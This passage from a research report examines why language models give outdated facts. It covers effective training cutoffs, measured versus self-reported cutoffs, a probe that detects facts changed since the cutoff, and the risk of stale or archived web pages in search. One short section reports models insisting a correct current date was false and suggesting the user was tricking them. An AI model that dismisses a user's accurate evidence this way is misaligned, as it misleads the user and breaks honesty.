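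These comparisons of where to put the date come from single runs about one reform in one language, and the researchers designed them after seeing their first results. Some of the old answers were also defensible. Someone who asks which province an abolished district is in may want the old province, and two Claude models seem to have interpreted the question that way, since they usually put the new province first when the question used a ward's new name.

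Including a date in the question also made some answers worse. It led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, to move some places to a neighbouring province when their province had not changed, which lowered accuracy on such places by around 20 points. A model could make a similar mistake about organizations by saying that an open institute had closed because the question included a recent date. The date experiments did not measure that risk, since they asked which province a place was in, not whether a province still existed.

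Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, help explain why a year in the question has so much effect. They gave four open models sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", then changed the year to 2020, which changes the correct answer from Real Madrid to Juventus. By blocking connections inside the models, they found that the year influences the answer by two routes. In the earlier layers, it changes how the model represents Ronaldo. From the middle layers onward, it also directly affects the position where the model predicts the next word.

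To test the first route, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the subject's name from a sentence containing one year into the same sentence containing a different year. The model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the first year, while other clubs from the player's career became only slightly more likely. At most about a quarter of the effect came from a representation of the year that would fit any subject. The year therefore helps to select among facts the model has stored about that person.

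A date in the system prompt may be less effective because nothing ties it to the name in the question, but Niwa and colleagues tested only years within the sentence. They also kept only facts for which the model correctly gave different answers for at least two years. For an institute, the model would already have to know about both its work and its closure. Someone asking about an institute that may have closed should put the date in the question, though this won't help if the model never learned about the closure.

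### Why knowledge can be older than the cutoff

Even when a model's training data runs to 2023, much of what it has learned about a subject may date from years earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a source reflects. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well models predicted each version. They took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

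For the RedPajama models, that month was in mid-2019, although their training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched the data and found that over 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use heavily. A crawl from 2023 can contain versions of an article from as far back as 2016, partly because other websites copy articles and don't update them.

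Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but their software often misses near-copies, such as pages that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. An old version of an article can therefore appear many times while the newest appears once. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, another training dataset, deliberately included Wikipedia's March 2020 text three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. A model trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

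For New York Times articles, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found effective cutoffs that agreed with the end of the training data. A newspaper publishes an article once, whereas old copies of an encyclopedia page stay online after editors update it. If the same is true of pages about organizations, old copies add to the present-tense descriptions that can already outnumber reports of a closure. Old copies can also mislead a model when it searches the web.

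Checking the cause of such a gap requires access to the training data. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that the team could do this for the first OLMo models because Ai2 had published their data. The team also tested some closed models but could not verify those results.

Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the Wikipedia method to more models and used it to estimate when their training data ends. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.7 years, compared with 10 months for the tense-based year. But the two methods measure different things, so they need not agree. The larger OLMo 2 model's data ends in December 2023, its tense-based year is 2024, and the Wikipedia versions it predicts best are from September 2018. Such a model could write as if it were 2024 while describing an institute as it was in 2018.

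Another of their tests suggests that this happens with facts too. They asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the most recent winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was correct when their training data ended only 4 percent of the time, and a real but older answer 81 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54 percent of the questions and were up to date on 25 percent. The results show that a model's choice of tense can be nearly up to date when its facts are not. But these were small models, and prize winners change more often than institutes close, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would describe a closed institute as open.

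### Stated, claimed and measured cutoffs

People who use a commercial model cannot inspect its training data, but they can test it on dated events. Pęzik and colleagues built their benchmark, LLMLagBench, from 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. Each has an answer that a model could hardly guess in advance, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given day. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method called changepoint detection finds the dates at which the average score drops. The researchers compared those dates with the developer's published cutoff and the cutoff the model gave when asked.

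| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

All three models gave a cutoff date earlier than both the developer's date and the last measured drop. This is common in the results, but for one version of GPT-4o, the model's answer, the developer's date and the last drop were all October 2023. Asking a model when its knowledge ends is a poor way to find out, and its answer may come from its fine-tuning examples, as the stated year did in OLMo 2.

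Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest early drops like the first may reflect separate phases of training. However, at least eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the second half of February 2023, and so many unrelated models are unlikely to share a training schedule. The questions may become harder at that point, or the developers may rely on the same web text, which covers later events less well.

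More recent measurements agree better with some developers' dates. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests financial knowledge and places Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff in February 2025, which is close to the date Anthropic gives for the model's reliable knowledge and five months before its training data ends. For a Gemini model from Google, the stated and measured dates are both March 2026. Developers of open models often publish less. *Re-Search* (2026) lists no official cutoff for one Qwen model and uses an outside audit's estimate of December 2024. The same audit puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash's effective cutoff at July 2025, two months after the only date its developer gives.

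All these measured dates reflect what models know about widely reported news or financial markets, so even an accurate one can't replace the date of a model's last evidence about a particular organization.

### Models that reject the date

Some models have made the opposite mistake and disputed a correct date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two reports from 2025. In November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept finding reasons why he must be tricking it. In September, the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although Google listed its knowledge cutoff as June 2025.

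These two anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs or whether newer models still have it. The second is more surprising because the date in question fell before the model's stated cutoff. One possible explanation is that the cutoff a model reports can differ from its measured cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021 but could answer questions about events from two years later. A model that places its own cutoff too early might treat events in its training data as if they had not happened yet.

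A model that rejects the date could also reject news of a closure. Suppose a user pastes in a notice that the Harbour Institute closed in March 2026, and the model responds as if it were still 2024. It might call the notice a forgery or describe the closure as a plan. The user would then get a false-present error despite having supplied the evidence the model lacked.

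## Can a model tell from the inside that something it knows has expired?

A model that accepts today's date still has to work out which of its facts have expired. Its confidence is an unreliable guide, because it depends on how strongly the training text supports an answer, and that text can strongly support an outdated one. If every document about the Harbour Institute named the same director until the training text ended, the model can be as confident in that name as in a fact that never changes. A later change of director can't lower that confidence, because the model's parameters contain no trace of it.

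Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reveal whether its knowledge has expired. Semantic entropy, a common test for invented answers, measures how much the meanings of repeated answers differ. Invented names tend to vary between attempts, but a model that has learned an outdated name well will give it every time.

A familiar name also makes a model more likely to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some features in Google's Gemma 2 models that activate on names the model can recall facts about, and others that activate on names it can't. Strengthening an "unknown name" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly every question, while strengthening a "known name" feature made it invent details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. These features reflect whether the model has facts about a name, not whether those facts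 are still true. This suggests that a well-known institute would still activate the "known name" features after it closed.

A small model that declines to answer may be reacting to a year in the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its cutoff, and nearly every question about such events named a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got more than half of them wrong. Questions about an institute usually don't name a year.

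Studies of model confidence often leave out facts that change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) does not cover claims whose truth changes over time, and *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out questions such as who runs Apple, because the recorded answers may be out of date. Good calibration in such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence would drop when an organization it knows about has closed.

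### Facts with dated histories

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for a separate internal signal that a fact has changed. They took 1,342 Wikidata facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners, each with the dates when one holder replaced another. From these they wrote 3,511 questions about the years 2010 to 2026.

The study counts a fact as changed for a model if the recorded answer on 27 April 2026 differs from the one at the model's training cutoff. A fact can therefore have changed for Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, but not for Gemma 2, which has a cutoff of June 2024.

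The researchers sorted the models' answers into five main categories. These examples all come from Llama 2.

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and correct | No | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
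| Obsolete but current at the cutoff | Yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Tom Wolf was still governor when Llama 2's training data ended, so naming him was correct at the cutoff and became wrong only later. Thomas Tuchel had already left the football club PSG, so naming him was out of date even at the cutoff, and the post has since changed hands again. Toshiba is also a former holder, but Sharp took over before the cutoff, so the model could have learned the right answer. A confabulated answer matches no holder in the records.

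In the first version of the paper, about 72 percent of the answers in the three "changed" categories were confabulations, meaning they gave names that matched nobody on record. The share ranged from 52 percent for the larger Gemma model to 86 percent for Qwen 2.5. A detector of changed facts may therefore flag invented answers as well as outdated ones.

### The probe and its precautions

The researchers' detector, the drift probe, estimates how likely a fact is to have changed. Its score is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the model as it begins its answer. The researchers fitted the weights on questions labelled "changed" or "unchanged", without altering the model.

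They kept all questions about a given fact together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe could have memorized which names go with changed facts. In one error-detection task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for example, the identity of the item in the question was enough for an AUROC of 0.98, and activations added almost nothing.

The year in the question is another shortcut. A fact can only have changed after the cutoff, so a question about 2025 is much more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2015. Kazei found that a classifier given only a question's text correctly classified it as concerning events before or after the cutoff about 95 percent of the time. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested their probe only on years after each model's cutoff. In the first version of the paper, this lowered the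 average AUROC by 0.07.

The restriction reduces the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because a post is still more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2023. The researchers also deleted time markers from the questions and applied the same probe. The average AUROC across five models fell from 0.919 to 0.881, so the wording of the date helped the probe, but most of the signal came from elsewhere. Rephrasing the questions changed AUROC by 0.034 on average.

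### Results against confidence and correctness

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models on facts outside its training set, averaging 0.87. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.83 to 0.95, but those figures came from testing every layer and reporting the best one. The revised version uses only training facts to choose the layer, which is fairer and lowers the AUROC by only about 0.02 on average.

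Methods based on confidence, consistency between repeated answers, or probes for correct answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. But none of them had been trained to find changed facts. When the researchers retrained one on the same labels as the drift probe, it averaged about 0.8, so much of the gap comes from the labels rather than the drift probe itself.

Confidence probably also did badly because these models got many unchanged facts wrong. Token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words or word pieces, averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. Entropy can thus partly separate correct answers from stale ones, but it is also likely to be high for an unchanged fact that the model never learned. Confidence might be a more useful signal in a model that knew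 more of the unchanged facts. Even then, the model would give some outdated answers with high confidence, since 31 percent of the stale recalls had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

### How much does the past rate of change explain?

Some posts change hands every year and others once in a generation, and a model could learn the difference. To test how well this alone identifies expired facts, Elbadry and colleagues used the hazard formula to calculate a score, without activations, from each fact's number of changes per year before the cutoff and the time since the cutoff. On facts with at least one earlier change, the score reached an AUROC of 0.709. This was better than any of the confidence methods, but the probe reached 0.905 on the same questions.

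The probe outperformed the rate-based score on all four kinds of fact. The rate-based score did best on head coaches (0.810, against 0.920 for the probe), and both did worst on owners (0.652 for the rate-based score and 0.808 for the probe). Of the four, ownership is the closest to the fate of an organization, so the results for owners are a better guide to how such a probe might do on mergers and takeovers.

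The other 8 percent of questions concerned facts with no earlier change. Their past rates are all zero, so the rate-based score can't rank them and stays at 0.500, while the probe reached 0.777. This result is the most relevant to closures, because an institute that is still open has no earlier closure either, but the questions were about posts and owners. The result is also less precise, because there were only 82 such questions for three of the models.

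A better forecast would use more than the number of past changes. Pennsylvania limits governors to two consecutive terms, and it was public knowledge before Llama 2's cutoff that Wolf's second would end in January 2023. The probe could have picked up traces of this information, but the rate-based score could not. A better forecast could also use rates from similar posts when a fact had no history of its own. The difference between 0.709 and 0.905 therefore shows that the probe beats a crude forecast, but doesn't show that it uses information unavailable to any forecast.

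### The same question, two cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects what a particular model has learned. To test this, they asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs, so only the older model's knowledge was out of date. They scored each model with its own probe. Across 12 pairs, the older model received the higher score 97.5 to 99.8 percent of the time. For Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart, the figure was 99.2 percent on 128 questions.

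The researchers conclude that this rules out explanations based on the question, such as the fame of the person or club. But each probe learned from questions about years after its own model's cutoff, so one could treat 2024 as a risky year and the other as a safe one, even when the question is the same. Comparing the same two models on facts that had not changed between the cutoffs would help separate this effect of the year from knowledge of the fact.

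Some of the facts may also have been in the probes' training data. The largest comparison uses 985 questions, well over the 20% of the data held out for testing, and the paper does not mention training new probes for it. Scores this close to perfect would be less surprising if the probes had been trained on many of the same facts.

Another comparison avoids the problem of using two different probes. In both anachronisms and stale recalls, the model names a former holder, but only in stale recalls has the fact changed since the cutoff. On all six models, the probe's average score was below zero for anachronisms and above zero for stale recalls, so the probe is not just detecting old names. The evidence is weakest for Qwen 2.5, which gave only 18 stale recalls in the whole dataset.

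### What the near-right angle means

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of a model's activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained two further probes, one for correct answers and one for uncertainty. On every model, the drift direction was at least 82 degrees from both. At 90 degrees, moving along one direction would not change the score on the other. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that any method based on correctness or uncertainty is "by construction" unable to detect drift.

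The angle alone is weak support for that conclusion, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Directions that far apart can also have the same effect. Kazei found two directions in Qwen3-1.7B that were 81 degrees apart, and pushing the activations far enough along either one made the model start its answer with the wording of a refusal.

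A stronger test removes the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and trains a new drift probe on what remains. This changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. Removing ten directions for correctness changed it by at most 0.012, and removing ten for uncertainty changed it by at most 0.007. But this test can miss real relationships, because removing ten directions for correctness or uncertainty lowered the AUROC for the other by at most 0.020, even though the two are clearly related.

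The researchers also compared average activations, without training a probe. By that measure, the direction for changed facts was as little as 53 degrees from the direction for uncertainty. The two directions therefore overlap somewhat, but the probe can find changed facts without relying on the overlap.

### How could old text give a sign of later events?

If a model's stated cutoff is accurate, its parameters hold no record of later events, so the probe must be picking up signs in older text that a change was likely.

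Models seem to treat changeable facts differently from fixed ones. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of fact in six language models and consistently found differences in confidence, internal representation and response to updates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that handle time-dependent facts. Disabling these heads caused errors about which answer belonged to which time, but did not affect fixed facts. Either result would allow a probe to detect how changeable a fact is.

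A model may also retain some trace of when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another. They replaced the real names with random strings so that earlier knowledge couldn't interfere. A probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for people the probe had not been trained on. After the model was trained for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 percent.

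If ordinary training leaves similar traces, a model could detect that everything it learned about the Harbour Institute came early in training. But a model may not be trained on documents in the order people wrote them. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, the activations for that set moved to the "most recent" end. Likewise, training on an old copy of the institute's website late in the process might make old information look recent.

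Elbadry and colleagues suggest another source: competition between the names a model has stored for the same post. They pushed activations along a direction that separates stale from correct answers. In all five models tested, this made the outdated name less likely and left the current name at least as likely as before. Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and at most 9 percent of answers from three other models, so the models seem to make little use of it when they answer. This direction differs from the probe's, so the experiment doesn't show what the probe relies on. If competition between names matters, closures that leave no successor will be harder to detect.

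Studies disagree about whether a model's activations generally hold more knowledge than its answers reveal. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters on three sets of knowledge questions. In all 36 combinations of model and question set, a direction in the activations was worse at identifying the correct answer than the model's own output. By contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, reports that simple formulas fitted to activations often estimated economic statistics better than the models' written answers did.

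Neither result contradicts the drift probe. A model's output shows which answer it favours, so the activations may add little about that, but the output need not show how long the answer is likely to last. The best-supported reading is that the activations contain a fairly good forecast of change, which partly reflects learned volatility. It is unclear how much also comes from knowledge specific to one model, because the test with two cutoffs has the weaknesses described above.

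### Choosing which answers to check

Looking up every answer takes time and money, so a system could use the drift probe to decide which ones to check. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by ranking the test questions and supplying the correct answers for the top 20 percent.

| Ranking method | Stale facts caught by checking 20% of questions |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Probe for correct answers | 29% |
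| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. Checking 20 percent of the questions gave 76.5 percent correct answers when they were selected using the probe, 73.0 percent using entropy and 71.7 percent at random. A real search would do worse than this simulation because it can return the wrong page or an old one.

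Entropy did surprisingly well in the simulation given its near-chance AUROC, so the simulation and the AUROC test may not count the same cases. A separate test on four models came closer to measuring outdated answers, because it counted errors only where the model had named a real holder. With 20 percent of the questions checked, the drift probe caught 66 percent of these errors and the best alternative caught 34 percent.

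For facts that had not changed before, the probe's advantage over entropy nearly disappeared, with the probe catching 48 percent and entropy 44 percent. If those shares applied to 1,000 institutes, of which 100 had closed, checking 200 of them would uncover 48 closures with the probe, 44 with entropy and 20 at random. Even with the probe, a model would still describe 52 closed institutes as open.

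### What the probe leaves out

The study includes no closures, because every question needs a recorded holder for the year it asks about, and the researchers left out gaps between holders. A dissolved football club, for example, has no current coach to compare with the model's answer. Applying these results to closures is therefore an inference, and a probe for closures would need its own examples.

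Those examples would take time to collect because they must be closures that happened after the model's cutoff. At the closure rate assumed for the Harbour Institute, 1,000 institutes would provide only a few dozen in the first year. The probe can be trained without knowing the exact cutoff. In an extended test with 18 kinds of fact, training it as if the cutoff were known only to within a year either way lowered AUROC from 0.882 to 0.840.

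The probe is also weaker on obscure facts. The researchers counted how often a fact's holders appear near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. Facts about a three-person institute would probably fall in the lowest quarter.

All six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models. They tested short answers in English, not descriptions of several sentences. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a test on a larger model. The probe needs a model's activations, so only the developer, or someone running a model with public parameters, could use it.

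Even a reliable drift probe would not catch a model describing the NEDA helpline as open, which is the mistake Anthropic's line about NEDA is meant to prevent. The helpline closed long before Claude Opus 5's cutoff, so this mistake would be an anachronism, and the drift probe is designed to give anachronisms low scores.

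## Can a web search settle the matter when the page found may be an old copy?

A web search can catch a mistake that a drift probe can't. News that NEDA's helpline has closed is online, so a model that searches may find it even if it didn't learn about the closure in training. The same search may return pages from when the helpline was open, or newer pages that still recommended it, like the Town of Sudbury's.

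### How the web keeps a closed organization looking open

An organization's website stays online until somebody takes it down or stops paying for it, which can take many years. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues sampled web pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 62 percent still loaded. The sample mixes open and closed organizations, and the pages of closed ones presumably disappear faster. Even so, a page that loads is poor evidence that the organization still operates.

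Many of the pages that disappear survive as copies. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a check of 5.4 million addresses from that study against the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public store of old web pages. About 26 percent of the addresses no longer worked, and the Wayback Machine had copies for more than half of those. With its help, a related project has repaired over 30 million broken links on hundreds of wikis. A model that uses one of these copies needs the date the archive made it, and retrieval software that passes on only the text of a page would drop that date.

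Search engines also store and redistribute content after it has gone out of date, according to Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *HoH*, though the study doesn't measure how old such copies are. Search engines show a short extract (snippet) from the page under each result, and a model may read nothing else. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) give an example in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that it was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on that site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A closed institute has no staff to maintain its website, as a large company like PayPal does.

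Encyclopedias can be slow to record that something has ended. For *Early Discovery of Disappearing Entities in Microblogs*, Akasaki, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2022) trained a program to recognize Twitter posts about things that were ending. On average, it detected the end of services, facilities and events more than 100 days before Wikipedia recorded it, though Wikipedia recorded people's deaths with little or no delay. The 100 days overstate Wikipedia's delay because some endings were announced in advance, and people wrote that Google+ was being shut down while it was still running. Editors did eventually update those Wikipedia articles, but copies on other websites and entries in local directories may never be updated.

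Finally, somebody else can buy an organization's web address after it lapses. The security company Infoblox found that 24.5 percent of new .com registrations were for previously registered addresses, according to Security Affairs' *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware*. The buyer also gets the address's existing links and reputation. *Domain-Z*, an earlier study, calls this residual trust and identifies 238,279 expired addresses that malware had contacted and that buyers then re-registered for malicious use. Other buyers use the addresses for scams, illegal streaming or online gambling, according to ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers*.

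None of these figures measures how often the web address of a closed organization changes hands. A casino site at the Harbour Institute's old address would at least suggest that something had happened to the institute. A buyer who restored the institute's old pages to keep its visitors would be harder to spot, because the site would look familiar and recently maintained. The Internet Archive's check would count either site as working, since it relied on the server's status code and ignored the page's contents. A blog post, *pew research on link rot* (2024), calls this problem content drift, meaning that an address leads to something different from before, and distinguishes it from link rot, meaning that an address stops working.

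### Three dates for one page

Suppose the Harbour Institute wrote its "About" page in May 2021 and closed in March 2026, and a search engine stored a copy of the page in September 2026. The page was already out of date when the copy was stored. A user who asks whether the institute is open needs the closing date, which appears nowhere on the page.

The storage date shows only that a server was still running that day. The date of writing is more useful because it shows that somebody at the institute was active then, and it can serve as the last evidence date if the model finds nothing newer. But the date printed on a page may be neither, because a website can update the year in its copyright line automatically, and a publisher can put a new date on an old article without checking its contents.

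A recently written page can still make outdated claims if its writer was outside the organization. For example, a directory editor might copy an old description in 2026. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, therefore distinguish a document's date from the period it applies to. Their experiments show that models handle the two very differently.

### What one outdated document can do

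Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. A well-known reversal of this kind came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers first asked a model each question without any document. They then asked again with a line of outdated guidance, labelled with its year, and counted how many of the model's correct answers became wrong.

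The outdated line overturned 30 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's correct medical answers (16 of 53) and 37 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's (19 of 51), even though the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document over their own knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Larger models did no better, and with that instruction the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 91 percent of its correct medical answers (58 of 64).

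OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The share overturned was smaller in other fields, at 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so its medical result may reflect an instruction to follow the document. They also counted vague answers as overturned, and they showed the model only the outdated line, whereas a model that searches the web usually sees several documents.

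When the researchers replaced the outdated medical guidance with the current version, each of six open models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, including nearly all of those it had got wrong unaided. If this carries over to closures, a model that finds a closing notice will probably rely on it, but it may rely just as readily on an old "About" page.

Noticing that a document might be out of date didn't protect the models much. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B marked 76 of the 87 outdated medical recommendations as uncertain. It could answer 49 of those 76 questions correctly unaided, but it still got 36 of the 49 wrong when told to follow the document. Llama-3.1-8B marked all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. A model that distrusted web pages so broadly would warn about many organizations that are still open.

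### A date on the page is not enough

To separate the effect of a date from the effect of a document's contents, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources gave the day the old guidance stopped applying. They showed each model the same old guidance twice, once with a current date before that day and once with a current date after it. A model that used the date well would give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one. In two further versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

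Each figure below is the percentage of the time a model gave the old answer while it was valid, minus the percentage after it had expired. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Current date only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only the current date, one of the two large models changed its answers for 6 of the 50 reversals and the other for 7. When the prompt stated the end date, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answers for all 50.

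Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably work out from ordinary dates whether a document still applies. That is slightly harsh, because the version with only the current date omits the information that matters. A later date shows only that time has passed, and a model that had never learned of the reversal would have no particular reason to abandon the old guidance. The result is still useful for anyone building a search tool. Printing today's date beside an old page will do little, but stating when its claims expired lets a large model answer correctly almost every time.

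Ranking newer documents higher helped only somewhat. The researchers gave a search system one current and two outdated documents per question. A re-ranker scored each document on its similarity to the question and its recency, with a small bonus for wording that marked a replacement. With correct dates, this lowered the error rate in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 50 percent in all four comparisons. Without dates, the error rate fell by at most 4 points, and it rose slightly in one comparison. With wrong dates, the system never chose the current document.

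Ranking pages by date could give the wrong answer about a closed institute even if every date were right. The institute's closing notice might be dated March 2026, while a directory entry dated August 2026 still describes it as open. Sorting by date would put the directory entry first.

### When old and current pages arrive together

Ouyang and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives both the current and outdated versions of a fact. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences whose facts had changed, and generated 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They tested three open models on 10,000 of these questions. They gave the models the current date and the date each document was last modified, and instructed them to prefer the most recent information.

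When Llama 3.1 70B received the current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93 percent of the questions correctly and 4 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When it also received one outdated passage, it answered 81 percent correctly and 15 percent wrongly. The same addition reduced the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers from 77 to 54 percent. Putting the newest passages first helped Llama but made Qwen worse.

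When the search stage had no preference for recent documents, its top five results included an outdated document for 88 percent of questions and a current one for 87 percent. A scoring rule that favoured recent documents lowered the first figure to about 50 percent, but it also lowered the second to 70 percent.

Newer models seem to cope better with such mixtures. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three models the page containing the right answer, surrounded by outdated ones. Compared with seeing the right page alone, accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and by 6.3 and 7.5 points for the other two. The study has only 144 questions and uses a different method from Ouyang and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. All three models reasoned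 before answering, which may explain part of the difference.

Other kinds of page lowered scores more. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell 15.3 points when the researchers mixed in pages that gave plausible answers to a slightly different question and were often newer than the right page. For a closed institute, the equivalent might be a recent news story about another institute with a similar name. The loss grew to 27.8 points when the researchers added invented claims and old pages with refreshed dates. Dates influenced the models too, since swapping the dates of the outdated pages and the right page lowered scores by 7.3 points.

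In live searches, too, the models often had the right page and still answered wrongly. Hu and colleagues found that conflicting information in other pages was the most common cause of errors by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in their tests. Search was still well worth using, since GPT-5.4, the more accurate of the two, answered 70 percent of the questions correctly with it and 49 percent without it.

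Some errors occur because the model doesn't read the pages it finds. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 225 facts that had changed after its training cutoff. When Luna used its normal web search, it opened no page in 53.6 percent of cases. They then gave Luna and six open-model configurations identical search results. Across all seven, 6.4 percent of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

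Models may open pages more often for some questions than for others, so this gap doesn't prove that reading would have prevented the errors. A further test provides stronger evidence. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant page among search results, it endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player's club 14 times out of 50, each time without opening a page. When the researchers put that page in the prompt, it never endorsed the outdated claim. A smaller Qwen model improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49.

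### What changes when the organization has closed

These studies mostly cover facts with a replacement, such as new guidance or a new club, so applying them to closures is an inference. The closest cases are probably the 43 facts about people in the study by Walters and colleagues, which concern deaths. In most of the other tests, a current page existed and the model only had to find and prefer it. When an institute closes, the staff who would write such a page leave. NEDA could post a notice about its helpline because the charity itself was still running. A small institute that has run out of money will probably leave its website unchanged, with no notice of the closure.

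The experiments with only old documents are therefore the most relevant to closures. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, models that found only outdated passages gave more wrong answers than models that found no useful passage, because models that found nothing useful often said they didn't know. A model that searches for a closed institute and finds its old website could likewise become more confident without being better informed. To avoid this, it needs evidence that the institute closed or recent evidence that it is active, and a date on the page provides neither.

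The hazard formula gives a rough idea of how much a working website should lower the estimated chance of closure. With a closure rate of 0.05 a year and two years since the last evidence of activity, the Harbour Institute has a 9.5 percent chance of having closed. Suppose that 98 percent of open institutes have a working website, and that 70 percent of those that closed in the past two years still do. Finding that the website works then lowers the chance of closure only to 7.0 percent. If the whole site has gone, the chance rises to 61 percent. Both shares are assumptions, but with any similar pair, a missing site would still be much stronger evidence of closure than a working site is of continued operation.

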